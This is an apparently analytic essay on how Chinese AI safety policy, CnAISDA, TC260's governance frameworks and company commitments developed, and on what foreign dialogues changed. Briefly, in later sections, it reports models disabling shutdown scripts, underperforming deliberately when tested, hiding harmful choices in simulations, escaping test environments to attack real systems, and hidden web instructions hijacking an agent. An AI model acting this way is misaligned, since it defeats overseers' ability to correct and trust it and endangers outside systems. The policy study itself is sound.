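Wasil and Durgin collected statements about extreme risks. They searched in Chinese for "artificial general intelligence" (AI that matches people across most tasks), then for related terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritized officials and the academics who advise them. They found experts in both countries worried about AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control. One paper from Peking University argued that an intelligence explosion would by default end in catastrophe.

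Such a collection can show that these views exist in China, but not how common they are. Wasil and Durgin included only statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their search was not systematic. The collection also overlaps with the dialogues. Two of the Chinese scientists it quotes, Ya-Qin Zhang and Zeng Yi, signed IDAIS statements, and it includes those statements as further evidence of agreement. A quotation from Fang Binxing, a Chinese network security specialist, is more telling because it predates IDAIS and so cannot reflect its influence. He wrote in 2020 that AI defending its own survival could turn against people.

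Siddiqui and colleagues avoided part of this problem by leaving out international declarations and think-tank reports. They took 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, most from 2023 or later, and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two of the researchers then judged separately whether the countries' positions overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and talked through their disagreements. They did not measure how often the two judges had agreed.

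Among the risks, they found strong overlap only on unreliable systems and on users not knowing enough about the systems they deal with, both ordinary matters of product safety. They rated the overlap on dangerous capabilities as moderate, which may be too high. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for information on hazardous chemicals, but classed it with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. The American documents were more concerned with whether AI would make a weapon easier to build. They also discussed self-replication and escape from human control, the subjects closest to the IDAIS red lines, much more often than the Chinese documents did.

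Siddiqui works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the Venice statement, so he had some reason to hope for common ground on those subjects. That makes his finding that there was little more credible. However, the American half of the comparison is outdated, because much of it came from Biden's rescinded executive order.

### Access to officials, and the problem of agreement

IDAIS gained access to senior Chinese officials, who met the scientists in Beijing and again in Shanghai. According to IDAIS, the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines, but this is the organiser's own account, and the officials may have been being polite to distinguished guests.

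The case that the dialogues influenced China's official wording is weaker. 80,000 Hours' *China-related AI safety and governance* notes that China's 2025 AI governance framework recognises loss of human control as a serious threat. The scientists had been urging that view for two years, but TC260 had written about deception and self-replication in early 2024, and Fang had raised the danger in 2020. No binding rule, research budget or new institution has been traced to an IDAIS statement, leaving aside CnAISDA, whose origins are more complicated.

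Sceptics object that the dialogues gather people who already agree, and the lists of signatories largely support this. Of the 25 people IDAIS lists as signing in Beijing, 18 signed again in Venice. Bengio and Russell had been warning about advanced AI before they convened the first meeting. The first three statements list no signatories from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek. ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing but not in Venice. A statement from a group selected this way is weak evidence of what other Chinese experts think, though 80,000 Hours counts the Shanghai statement as a sign of growing Chinese interest in AI safety.

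Agreement among the participants isn't necessarily a fault, since the members of Haas's epistemic communities also agree with one another. A Chinese scientist who already worries about loss of control may still find it useful to show an official that Turing Award winners abroad share the worry. Fu Ying and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean who works on AI governance, are well placed to do this. If the dialogues had an effect, it probably came through such conversations after the foreign participants had left. Neither the officials nor the scientists have published a record of them.

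## How China came to set up a counterpart to the AI safety institutes

The founding of CnAISDA left better evidence than the scientists' joint statements did. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* later added what people had told him about how the idea reached the government. Sheehan had commented on drafts of the Carnegie study, so the two accounts are not fully independent. Both probably also rely on people who worked to get the institute founded and have reason to remember their own part as large.

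### The invitation to Bletchley

Britain's decision to invite China to its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 caused a row. The British government considered China's presence critical, but some American officials reportedly opposed it, according to Elmgren and Guest's November 2024 article *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Sheehan writes that Chinese leaders believed they were invited at the last minute. They sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology and former AI scientist. For the Paris summit of February 2025, they received an early invitation at leader level and sent a vice-premier from the Politburo. The better invitation was probably only part of the reason they sent someone more senior, since the Paris summit also focused less on danger than Bletchley had.

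China signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the United States, Britain, the European Union and 25 other countries. The declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI and promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of safety research. China was already interested in AI diplomacy and had published its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks earlier. But the invitation to Bletchley brought Chinese officials and experts into a discussion of catastrophic risk, and some of the experts stayed in it. Two of them, Zeng Yi and Zhang Ya-Qin, advised on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that Britain asked Yoshua Bengio to lead.

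Britain and the United States also used the summit to announce the first two AI safety institutes. The British institute started with about £50 million a year and planned to test, for example, whether a language model helps a novice launch a cyberattack. Chinese experts now had an organisation to copy as well as a warning to pass on, and Singer and colleagues trace the wish for a Chinese counterpart to this point.

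### From a conference panel to a party decision

The wish for a Chinese AI safety institute (AISI) became public in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed research centre. BAAI was used to hosting foreign safety researchers. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a survey by the American research institute IAPS, mentions safety forums at two of BAAI's annual conferences, with speakers such as Stuart Russell. The 2024 panel included Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Several Chinese panellists responded to his comments with enthusiasm for a Chinese AISI. Until then, according to Singer and colleagues, there had been no immediate sign that China might set one up.

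Chinese experts may have held the idea for months before voicing it in front of a foreign guest in this exchange. A few weeks later, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin made a fuller case at another conference. Elmgren and Guest report that Yao and Zhang called for a Chinese institute so that China could take part in the growing network of AISIs. The two scientists' reason matters because they gave it in public before the government had decided anything.

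Later that July, the Communist Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years. Its decision included the aim of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The party takes months to draft such a text, so the June panel is very unlikely to have led to this clause.

It is also unclear which dangers the drafters had in mind. They placed the clause among threats to public safety such as pandemics and cyberattacks, but the official explanation of the decision covered jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out, and Chinese officials had their own ideas about AI security well before foreigners began talking to them about AI safety. But a senior official in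 Jiangsu province read the clause broadly, writing in the *People's Daily* that it called for research on frontier safety and on keeping general-purpose models controllable.

Some people took the clause as a sign that the leadership might welcome an institute, though it did not mention one. Pressure from abroad was more direct. According to Sheehan, while the United States was preparing to host the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, foreign AI policy contacts told China that it would need its own institute "to even be considered for an invitation". Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to form one.

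Sheehan does not say who the foreign contacts were. If they were American or British officials, they were stating a condition of entry, which is ordinary diplomacy. If they were private researchers, they gave their Chinese colleagues an argument that a ministry could use even if it had no interest in loss of control.

### Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng

Singer and colleagues single out four people who helped build CnAISDA. One of them, Andrew Yao, brought scientific prestige. He is China's only Turing Award winner, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised him in a letter. Yao was also unusually blunt for someone so close to the establishment. In July 2024 he told a Shanghai audience that people had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than themselves, and that it would eliminate them if they did nothing.

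Xue Lan had experience turning such worries into policy. He advises the State Council and heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, which co-hosted the launch in Paris. In 2021 an expert committee he chaired under the science ministry published ethical norms for AI, which called for it to always remain under human control.

Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, presented CnAISDA to foreigners, although its website did not list her. Her centre at Tsinghua had been holding talks with American think tanks for years. She announced in Paris and in a *South China Morning Post* article that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of an AISI. In the article she also adapted the foreign argument about safety to suit a Chinese interest, arguing that openly released models, where Chinese companies are strong, can be safer because outsiders can find their faults. That put her at odds with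 Bengio, who has warned of catastrophic risks from releasing powerful models openly.

Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had perhaps the widest contacts abroad. He had briefed the UN Security Council on AI and sat on the UN's AI advisory body. In China he was as much a competitor as an ally, because he led one of the other organizations hoping to become the national institute.

All four had spoken or written about AI safety before Tegmark's panel, Fu as early as 2019. Their beliefs therefore did not come from foreign contacts in 2024, although earlier meetings abroad may have helped form them. They fit the description of policy entrepreneurs well, since they had a cause and good access, and were waiting for an opportunity.

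### Rival bids

The government took months to decide on a counterpart. Shanghai had set up a safety body in July 2024, and Beijing followed in September with Zeng's. Zeng's body called itself Beijing-AISI and soon hosted a meeting with the British institute. Such a meeting could help a local body look like the natural choice for the national role. Websites also appeared claiming to represent a Chinese AISI. Sheehan heard that parts of the central bureaucracy were competing to control the new body too.

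Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that September naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA later used. He may have been describing a plan already under discussion, or promoting his own network, which he had first announced in June under a slightly different name. Either way, the idea was circulating five months before Paris.

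Pride also made the decision harder. Elmgren and Guest wrote that it would be embarrassing for China to copy a Western model to join a Western-led network and then not be admitted. There was reason to think this might happen. When the network met in San Francisco in November 2024, China was not among its ten members, which were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. A few Chinese experts attended some of the meetings as individuals.

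Kenya and Australia were invited without having institutes, so the rule that the foreign contacts described to China did not apply to everyone. The contacts may have been passing on a condition meant only for China, guessing, or giving a polite reason for a refusal that had other causes. DigiChina mentions that the organisers may simply have wanted to start with "like-minded" partners.

### What the founders created

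CnAISDA made its public debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris summit. Its eight founders were:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation;
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), both linked to the industry ministry.

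CCID's inclusion was surprising because it had little to do with AI. It serves industry associations, including the one for semiconductors, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to argue for development against the safety experts. Beijing-AISI and the Shanghai body were not on the list, though Zeng was among CnAISDA's experts.

A coalition meant the government did not have to choose one organisation over the others, and Canada, France and India had also spread the work over existing organisations. CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in talks with foreign institutes and to advise the government. At launch it had no apparent mandate to test models itself, unlike the British and American institutes, though several of its members already ran tests and continued to do so. Singer and colleagues found no separate staff or budget, and the contact address and telephone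 number were Tsinghua's.

Even its relationship to the state was unclear. It is not formally part of the government, but Fu said that it had government support, and Sheehan and others heard that it came under the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the powerful economic planning agency that now also coordinates AI policy.

The document the founders presented in Paris was more ambitious than the organisation. It proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, and called for the world to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. France and India had announced their own institutes a few weeks earlier, and neither had discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control.

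### A victory for the advocates or a seat at the table

The Carnegie study calls CnAISDA a "significant victory" for Chinese experts who had long warned about catastrophic risk, but it also concludes that the government probably supported CnAISDA mainly to take part in global discussions. Both can be true, since the first is about what the experts wanted and the second is about what the government wanted, but they suggest different things about what might persuade China next time.

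CnAISDA's design fits a wish for a seat in international discussions better than a fear of losing control of AI. Leaders with that fear would probably have funded staff and ordered tests, and there is no sign that they did either. The apparent lack of tests is weaker evidence than the lack of staff, because CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were already testing models. CnAISDA's website was only in English, and its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Both would be rather odd for a body meant to protect China from its own models.

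In November 2024, before CnAISDA launched, Elmgren and Guest wrote that a Chinese institute would probably have to balance domestic interests, look distinctly Chinese and add to the country's prestige, and that it might take the form of a consortium. They could not have fitted this prediction to the outcome, but they later co-wrote the Carnegie study and may have been inclined to see in CnAISDA what they had expected.

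China wanted a seat in the network, but the advocates very probably influenced who would speak for China and what they would say. The European Union was represented by its AI Office, a regulator that does almost no research, so China could also have named an existing agency and left the scientists out. Instead it chose a coalition centred on Tsinghua, where three of the four advocates work. A government that only wanted admission also had no need to mention existential risk in Paris, when other countries were saying less about it.

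A sudden shock is the easiest of the other explanations to rule out, because the plan had already been circulating for months when the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the world with its R1 model in January 2025. Domestic politics explains the coalition and much of the delay, and copying explains where the idea of an AISI came from. Neither explains why China needed a body specifically to deal with foreign AISIs. Prestige does, but only because other governments had formed a network without China.

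Sheehan's account links that network to the Chinese decision, and Yao and Zhang gave the same reason in July 2024, months before the outcome was known. The one gap in the evidence is the lack of a document showing that officials accepted the argument. Foreign contact therefore probably did cause CnAISDA, in the sense that China would not have created such a body at about that time without the AISIs and their network. Most of the credit belongs to the governments that founded them. Tegmark and other private visitors played a smaller part, mainly by giving Chinese experts occasions to make the case.

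### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA counts as a new institution on the scale of results, but a weak one, because its mandate is more to discuss the problem than to work on it. Its first large public event was a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), this was the first of the conference's main sessions to focus explicitly on AI safety. At the session, an NDRC official publicly confirmed that the founders had acted "with the support of the government". The head of CAICT warned that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

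The session also produced an updated set of voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies. The text, reposted from CAICT by the Chinese security site Secrss (2025), presents them as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, led by CAICT. An industry alliance run from CAICT had issued the first version in December 2024, before CnAISDA's launch, so CnAISDA was mostly adding its name to existing work. The new version added a promise to cooperate internationally and a vaguer one to prevent risks "in frontier fields".

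It is uncertain which companies signed. Concordia AI counted five new companies joining the original 17, but the three Carnegie researchers noted in a follow-up for AI Frontiers, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, that DeepSeek was missing from the second round. They also found that CnAISDA still had no staff, budget or Chinese-language website of its own.

In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed-door evening on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, again in Shanghai. Yao spoke about misuse and loss of control, and Xue about measuring national AI capabilities. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), published by Xue's Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India and science officials from foreign embassies. The institute co-hosted the evening, so its calling the event a success means little,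 but the guest list suggests that foreigners now know whom to approach.

CnAISDA's members still do the technical work. In 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for its own safety assessments, according to the newsletter ChinAI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a new national standards group on AI safety. Zhou is also one of CnAISDA's experts. The association may have given him and others more standing, but Sheehan could not tell in 2026 whether it had any power beyond that of its members.

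An April 2025 Politburo meeting on AI warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Singer and colleagues cited the meeting as a sign that CnAISDA might be influencing China's top leaders, but the expert who briefed it was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, which is not a member of CnAISDA. Three months later Zheng warned in public that self-improving AI could escape human control, so the concern may have reached the Politburo through him.

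In July 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American institute that warns of human extinction, cites both the speech and CnAISDA as evidence that China wants to cooperate. The memo dates CnAISDA's founding four months too late and does not mention how little the association can do. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech said it was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI in particular, but doubted that he meant quite the same thing by it as safety researchers do. Nothing public connects the phrase to CnAISDA.

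China has still not joined the network. The network's members have dropped "safety" from its name, which is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI (2026) lists the same ten members as in San Francisco. In March 2025, after the launch, the United States made China's admission less likely by adding BAAI to its Entity List, which restricts trade with foreign organisations that the US government considers a security risk.

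China has meanwhile founded its own international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that it began work in Shanghai in July 2026, with members including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia. If the government supported CnAISDA mainly to get into other countries' meetings, it now needs CnAISDA less.

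## Chinese rules, standards and research: what local organisations changed

CnAISDA cannot compel Chinese companies to act. Other bodies regulate AI in China, and few foreigners meet the officials who draft the rules. Advocates of AI safety therefore depend on Chinese organisations that can reach those officials, or at least write material the officials read.

### Who writes the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the regulator that matters most to AI companies. According to Sheehan, it leads the drafting and enforcement of China's binding AI regulations, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and labels for AI-made content. It is also the office of a Communist Party commission on cyberspace chaired by Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff.

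The planning commission, the NDRC, had little role in AI policy until the release of ChatGPT made it clear how far China was behind. The leadership then asked the NDRC to coordinate the ministries but never announced this, and Sheehan cannot tell how well the arrangement works. The science ministry probably led the drafting of the 2017 AI plan. It still advises top leaders and funds research, but its role in regulation is now only indirect. The industry ministry co-signs the CAC's rules, and its think tank CAICT tests models.

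Party leaders set the political direction, the CAC and the ministries write the regulations, and standards bodies such as TC260 work out what companies should test and how. China often tries out a policy locally before adopting it nationally. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the American research organisation FAR.AI, counted six provincial-level governments with policies on large models. These policies were mainly meant to promote the technology, but they included provisions on safety testing.

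Professors advise government at every level, but it is hard to know how much influence they have. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes intense academic debate about governing AI that seems to have had little effect on policy.

According to Sheehan, the Chinese people best placed to talk to Americans often have little power, and those with power often have neither the experience nor the wish to talk to outsiders. The CAC, for example, deals mostly with ideology and domestic companies and has little practice discussing technical rules with foreign officials. The science ministry sent its vice-minister to Bletchley, but it doesn't write the regulations.

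### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is the best-known local organisation working on this problem. Its founder, Brian Tse, co-wrote the 2018 guide on outreach in China. He runs Concordia from Beijing and Singapore as a social enterprise, which means it can sell services as well as pursue a public purpose.

Much of its work explains China to foreigners. Its English-language newsletter summarises Chinese policies and research, and journalists abroad rely on its annual reports for figures. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). It also held a forum in Shanghai in July 2026, where the speakers included Yoshua Bengio, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

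In July 2025 Concordia AI and Zhou's laboratory published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets two thresholds for each danger it covers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. A developer can release a model that is below the "yellow line" and keep monitoring it. If the model crosses that line, the developer should add safeguards and restrict its use. If it crosses the "red line", the developer should halt its development or release.

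The laboratory tested recent models by this method and found none over a red line, but it could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The laboratory has state backing and develops its own models, so this framework had a better chance of affecting a developer than a report by outsiders would. But the laboratory might well have written something similar without Concordia AI, since it had its own safety researchers and Zhou already argued that safety and capability should advance together.

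Concordia AI also tests models itself. According to posts listed on its *AI Safety in China*, it found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. The posts also report that several models had crossed one of its key thresholds by August. Such results give Chinese officials local evidence, which they may find easier to use than a warning from abroad.

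### Money, travel and vocabulary

A 2016 law requires foreign non-profits to register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and puts the public-security authorities in charge of the system. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* cites research by Shawn Shieh of the British charity ODI, which found that many Chinese non-profits had received 80 to 90 per cent of their funding from abroad before the law. Within a few years, they were getting that share from Chinese sources.

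Chinese donors have not filled the funding gap in AI safety. The Charity Law, also passed in 2016, places charitable work under the party's leadership, and most large donors prefer education, which carries little political risk. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in 2023, compared with $557 billion in the United States. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and says that independent safety work in China has "basically no money". It finds that the independent organisations have few staff or are unclear about their finances.

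This affects what people can study. A young American researcher can join a small non-profit and spend years on an idea that no ministry or company cares about. In China, most of the jobs are in universities or state-backed institutes, where safety competes with other work and somebody senior has to approve the subject.

Travel is also difficult. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and wanted those who went anyway to report whom they had met. Holding dialogues in Singapore or Shanghai avoids part of this problem, but does little to replace the casual contact scientists have when they visit one another's laboratories.

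Local organisations must also write in terms that officials accept. A paper about AI ending humanity is easier to place if it talks about balancing development and security, or keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable". But China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese state's idea of AI safety includes political control, which is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. An organisation that uses the official vocabulary may help make that control look respectable.

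Shared vocabulary also makes influence harder to trace, because a phrase found in both Concordia AI's writing and a CAC document may have originally come from the party.

### From political content to loss of control

The CAC's early AI rules were mainly about "content security", which means keeping AI from spreading material that the party wants to suppress. Under the interim measures of July 2023, a company must register a chatbot or image generator before offering it to the Chinese public. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), each company tests its model against a bank of questions, regulators get access to the model before release, and both provincial and national authorities have to approve it. The authorities had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024.

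These rules are binding. There is no sign that AI safety advocates influenced them, and the party's concern with online speech explains them well enough. Still, they gave China a government check on models before release, which many advocates want elsewhere. Officials could add questions about biological weapons to that check.

The question bank draws on a TC260 document that is formally voluntary. Regulators can therefore give a voluntary standard force by building a compulsory test on it, which makes its drafters well worth reaching. So far the tests have changed less than they could have. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* noted that the final versions of China's first national standards on AI security, issued in 2025, still dealt with current harms.

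The broader change came with the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 published the first version in September 2024, and it covered loss of control as well as misuse in biology and cyberattacks. In September 2025, TC260 issued version 2.0 with CNCERT, the national team for cybersecurity emergencies, under the CAC's guidance. This version made preventing loss of control a general principle. It also sorted risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

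Version 2.0 is voluntary. In a 2025 analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan and Scott Singer suggested that it might preview technical standards and perhaps regulations. Sheehan has since written that TC260 is using the document's list of risks as a roadmap for batches of new standards.

One documented link between outreach and version 1.0 is a commentary explaining it to Chinese readers, which experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national research centre, wrote for a journal overseen by a government cybersecurity agency. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that they quoted both Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who warns about AI, and the statement from the IDAIS meeting in Venice. The scientists' statement therefore reached people close to the standards system. But the Venice meeting took place in the same month that TC260 published the framework, far too late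 to have shaped it. At most, the statement may have affected how officials read the framework or what they put in the next version.

TC260's new working group on AI safety, WG9, is writing many of the standards based on version 2.0. ChinaTalk calls WG9 arguably the most consequential AI safety body in China. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, has previously co-authored work with Concordia AI. This connection is the most promising way for a local organisation to influence Chinese rules, but nobody has shown that it led to any particular clause.

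TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two research bodies close to the CAC among the drafters, alongside unnamed institutes and companies. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* (2026) puts the total number of drafters at 26. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls for research into shared norms on catastrophic risk. It also states that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that people should watch whether it will outrun their ability to control it.

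The drafters give their reasons in a box on unexpected autonomous behaviour. They cite industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. The first example closely resembles experiments that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in 2025. The last fits the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Safety research from abroad therefore seems to have reached the drafters, though they could have read it online without attending a dialogue.

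The same document classes foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they can cut off the supply of chips and software. Chinese officials have added loss of control to a definition of safety that already included many national interests.

### What became binding in 2026

The new binding rules of 2026 concern AI's effects on users more than catastrophic risk. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that one regulation on AI companions bans AI partners for children. The revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but the clause adds no new duties for companies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

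The rules on AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, come closer to what safety advocates want. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and tells developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) calls this both a policy and a set of rules and mentions no penalties, so it is unclear how binding the policy is.

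China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, which Tse told Reuters would be the first of its kind in the world. If the final text requires developers to show that people can stop an agent, it would be the first binding Chinese rule to address loss of control directly. But it could deal mostly with data leaks and faulty permissions, the main concerns of a report on agent standards that Concordia AI summarised earlier in the year.

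There was a clear domestic reason for these rules. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, became popular in China in early 2026. In March, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could trick it into leaking data. A week later, the state security ministry published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" for OpenClaw's users, and posts about it passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, Concordia AI reported. With so many people using the product, officials had little need for foreign scientists to warn them that agents could misbehave.

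### What companies promised in Seoul and at home

Chinese companies have made two sets of voluntary promises. Zhipu AI was among the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the number of Chinese signatories later rose to three. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, endorsed a separate text from an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. The table compares the main points of both.

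| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Assign responsibility and enough resources | Fund dedicated safety teams |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training | Test for safety and security, including by deliberate attacks on the model |
| Thresholds | Define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable | Not among the main points |
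| Stopping | Do not develop or release a model whose risks stay above the threshold | Not among the main points |
| Security | Protect unreleased models from theft | Protect data, software and hardware |
| Openness | Publish how the company keeps the commitments, except for sensitive details | Increase transparency |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part outsiders play in assessing risks, if any | Allow outside oversight |
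| Research | Improve methods of assessing and reducing risks | Study frontier safety, especially for agents and robots |
| Follow-up | Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | Send CAICT details by 15 March 2025 |

The biggest difference is that companies that signed the Seoul text agreed to say in advance which risks would be too great and to hold back any model that exceeded them. A company could keep the main Chinese promises and still release a dangerous model, as long as it had tested the model thoroughly. However, CAICT asked its signatories for specifics, such as how they had organised their safety teams and which data they used for tests.

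CAICT's request is also good evidence of foreign influence, because it referred the companies to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules those two developers set themselves for dangerous capabilities. Both documents were public, so we can't infer much from this about whether private meetings mattered. But advocates abroad had spent years pressing Western companies to adopt such policies, so their work may have influenced China indirectly.

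### Have the companies kept their word?

ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025) reports that Concordia AI checked 13 leading Chinese developers up to June 2025. Nine had published technical reports, and three of those gave specific safety test results. None gave results on loss of control or on help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A later and larger count looks even worse. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted safety test results tied to a named model and excluded general claims of safety testing. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis found results for 31 models, and only nine of those models had results published at or before launch. At least six of the nine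 companies had endorsed the Chinese commitments.

That 3.6 per cent probably exaggerates the problem. The 857 releases include models from before either set of promises, and many must have been minor versions. SemiAnalysis also gave no equivalent figure for American companies. But it found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model together with public tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, which is harder to excuse.

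Companies may test more than they publish. The CAC sees results that the public does not, and a 2025 rule requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* describes how Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) published a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, then later took it down and said that future findings would go into state databases. Even a company that wants to be open may need the government's permission.

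The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed no Chinese company in its top three. Its reviewers praised some practices that Chinese law requires, including content labels and incident reports, and thought that domestic rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. This suggests that regulation has changed Chinese companies' behaviour more than the voluntary promises have. Z.ai's decision to release GLM-5.3 in stages, which Concordia AI noted in September 2026, may be an exception. The Seoul signatories had this kind of caution in mind, though Z.ai may have had commercial reasons for it.

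### Counting papers

Concordia AI keeps a database of technical papers on frontier AI safety from Chinese institutions, starting in April 2023. Its published averages are:

- about 7 papers a month in 2023;
- nearly 15 a month over roughly the six months before May 2024, in Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024);
- 18 a month in 2024;
- 26 a month in the year or so to June 2025, up from 11 a year earlier.

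The 11 is consistent with the 18 for 2024 if it is an average from the start of the database to the spring of 2024. The increase is large either way, but it doesn't show that Chinese researchers have shifted their attention to safety, because the total number of Chinese AI papers was also growing and Concordia AI doesn't compare the two.

Concordia AI's count of "key research groups" rose from 11 to 24 between May and December 2024. A group qualifies if one of its researchers has been a senior author, or "anchor author", of at least three frontier safety papers. If those papers can date from any time since 2023, a researcher who writes one a year will eventually qualify, and the number of groups will grow even if nobody publishes faster. Concordia AI also has an interest in showing that the field it promotes is thriving, although it did report that the number of papers held steady during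 2024.

Some of the work directly concerns loss of control. In one paper from early 2025, researchers ran 14,400 simulations in which 12 leading models made decisions in high-stakes situations such as wars. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to hide them. Some of the researchers came from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao leads. Yao helped convene IDAIS, so the dialogues have at least one participant who can direct research money and students towards the subject. He also had his own worries about advanced AI, and may have joined the dialogues because of them.

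Nobody has published a comparable series for funding. Restrictions on foreign grants make them an unlikely cause of the growth in papers. Most of the new groups are in universities, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory alone accounts for about a tenth of the papers in the database.

### Outreach or more capable models

A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* attributes the change in Chinese thinking largely to the development of the technology, and secondarily to groups inside China that raised the issues and got some attention from leaders. The timing of Chinese safety papers supports that order. They multiplied after ChatGPT, then levelled off in 2024, when IDAIS met twice and other dialogues were active. If outreach had been the main cause, the number of papers should have grown rapidly that year.

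Official concern followed a similar course. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that people might lose control of very advanced AI, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By then the scientists' dialogues had been going for two years. On 1 September 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, the CAC official Wang Lihong called for particular vigilance about models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. China's state security minister, meanwhile, warned that advanced American models threatened Chinese infrastructure, a concern that did not come from safety advocates.

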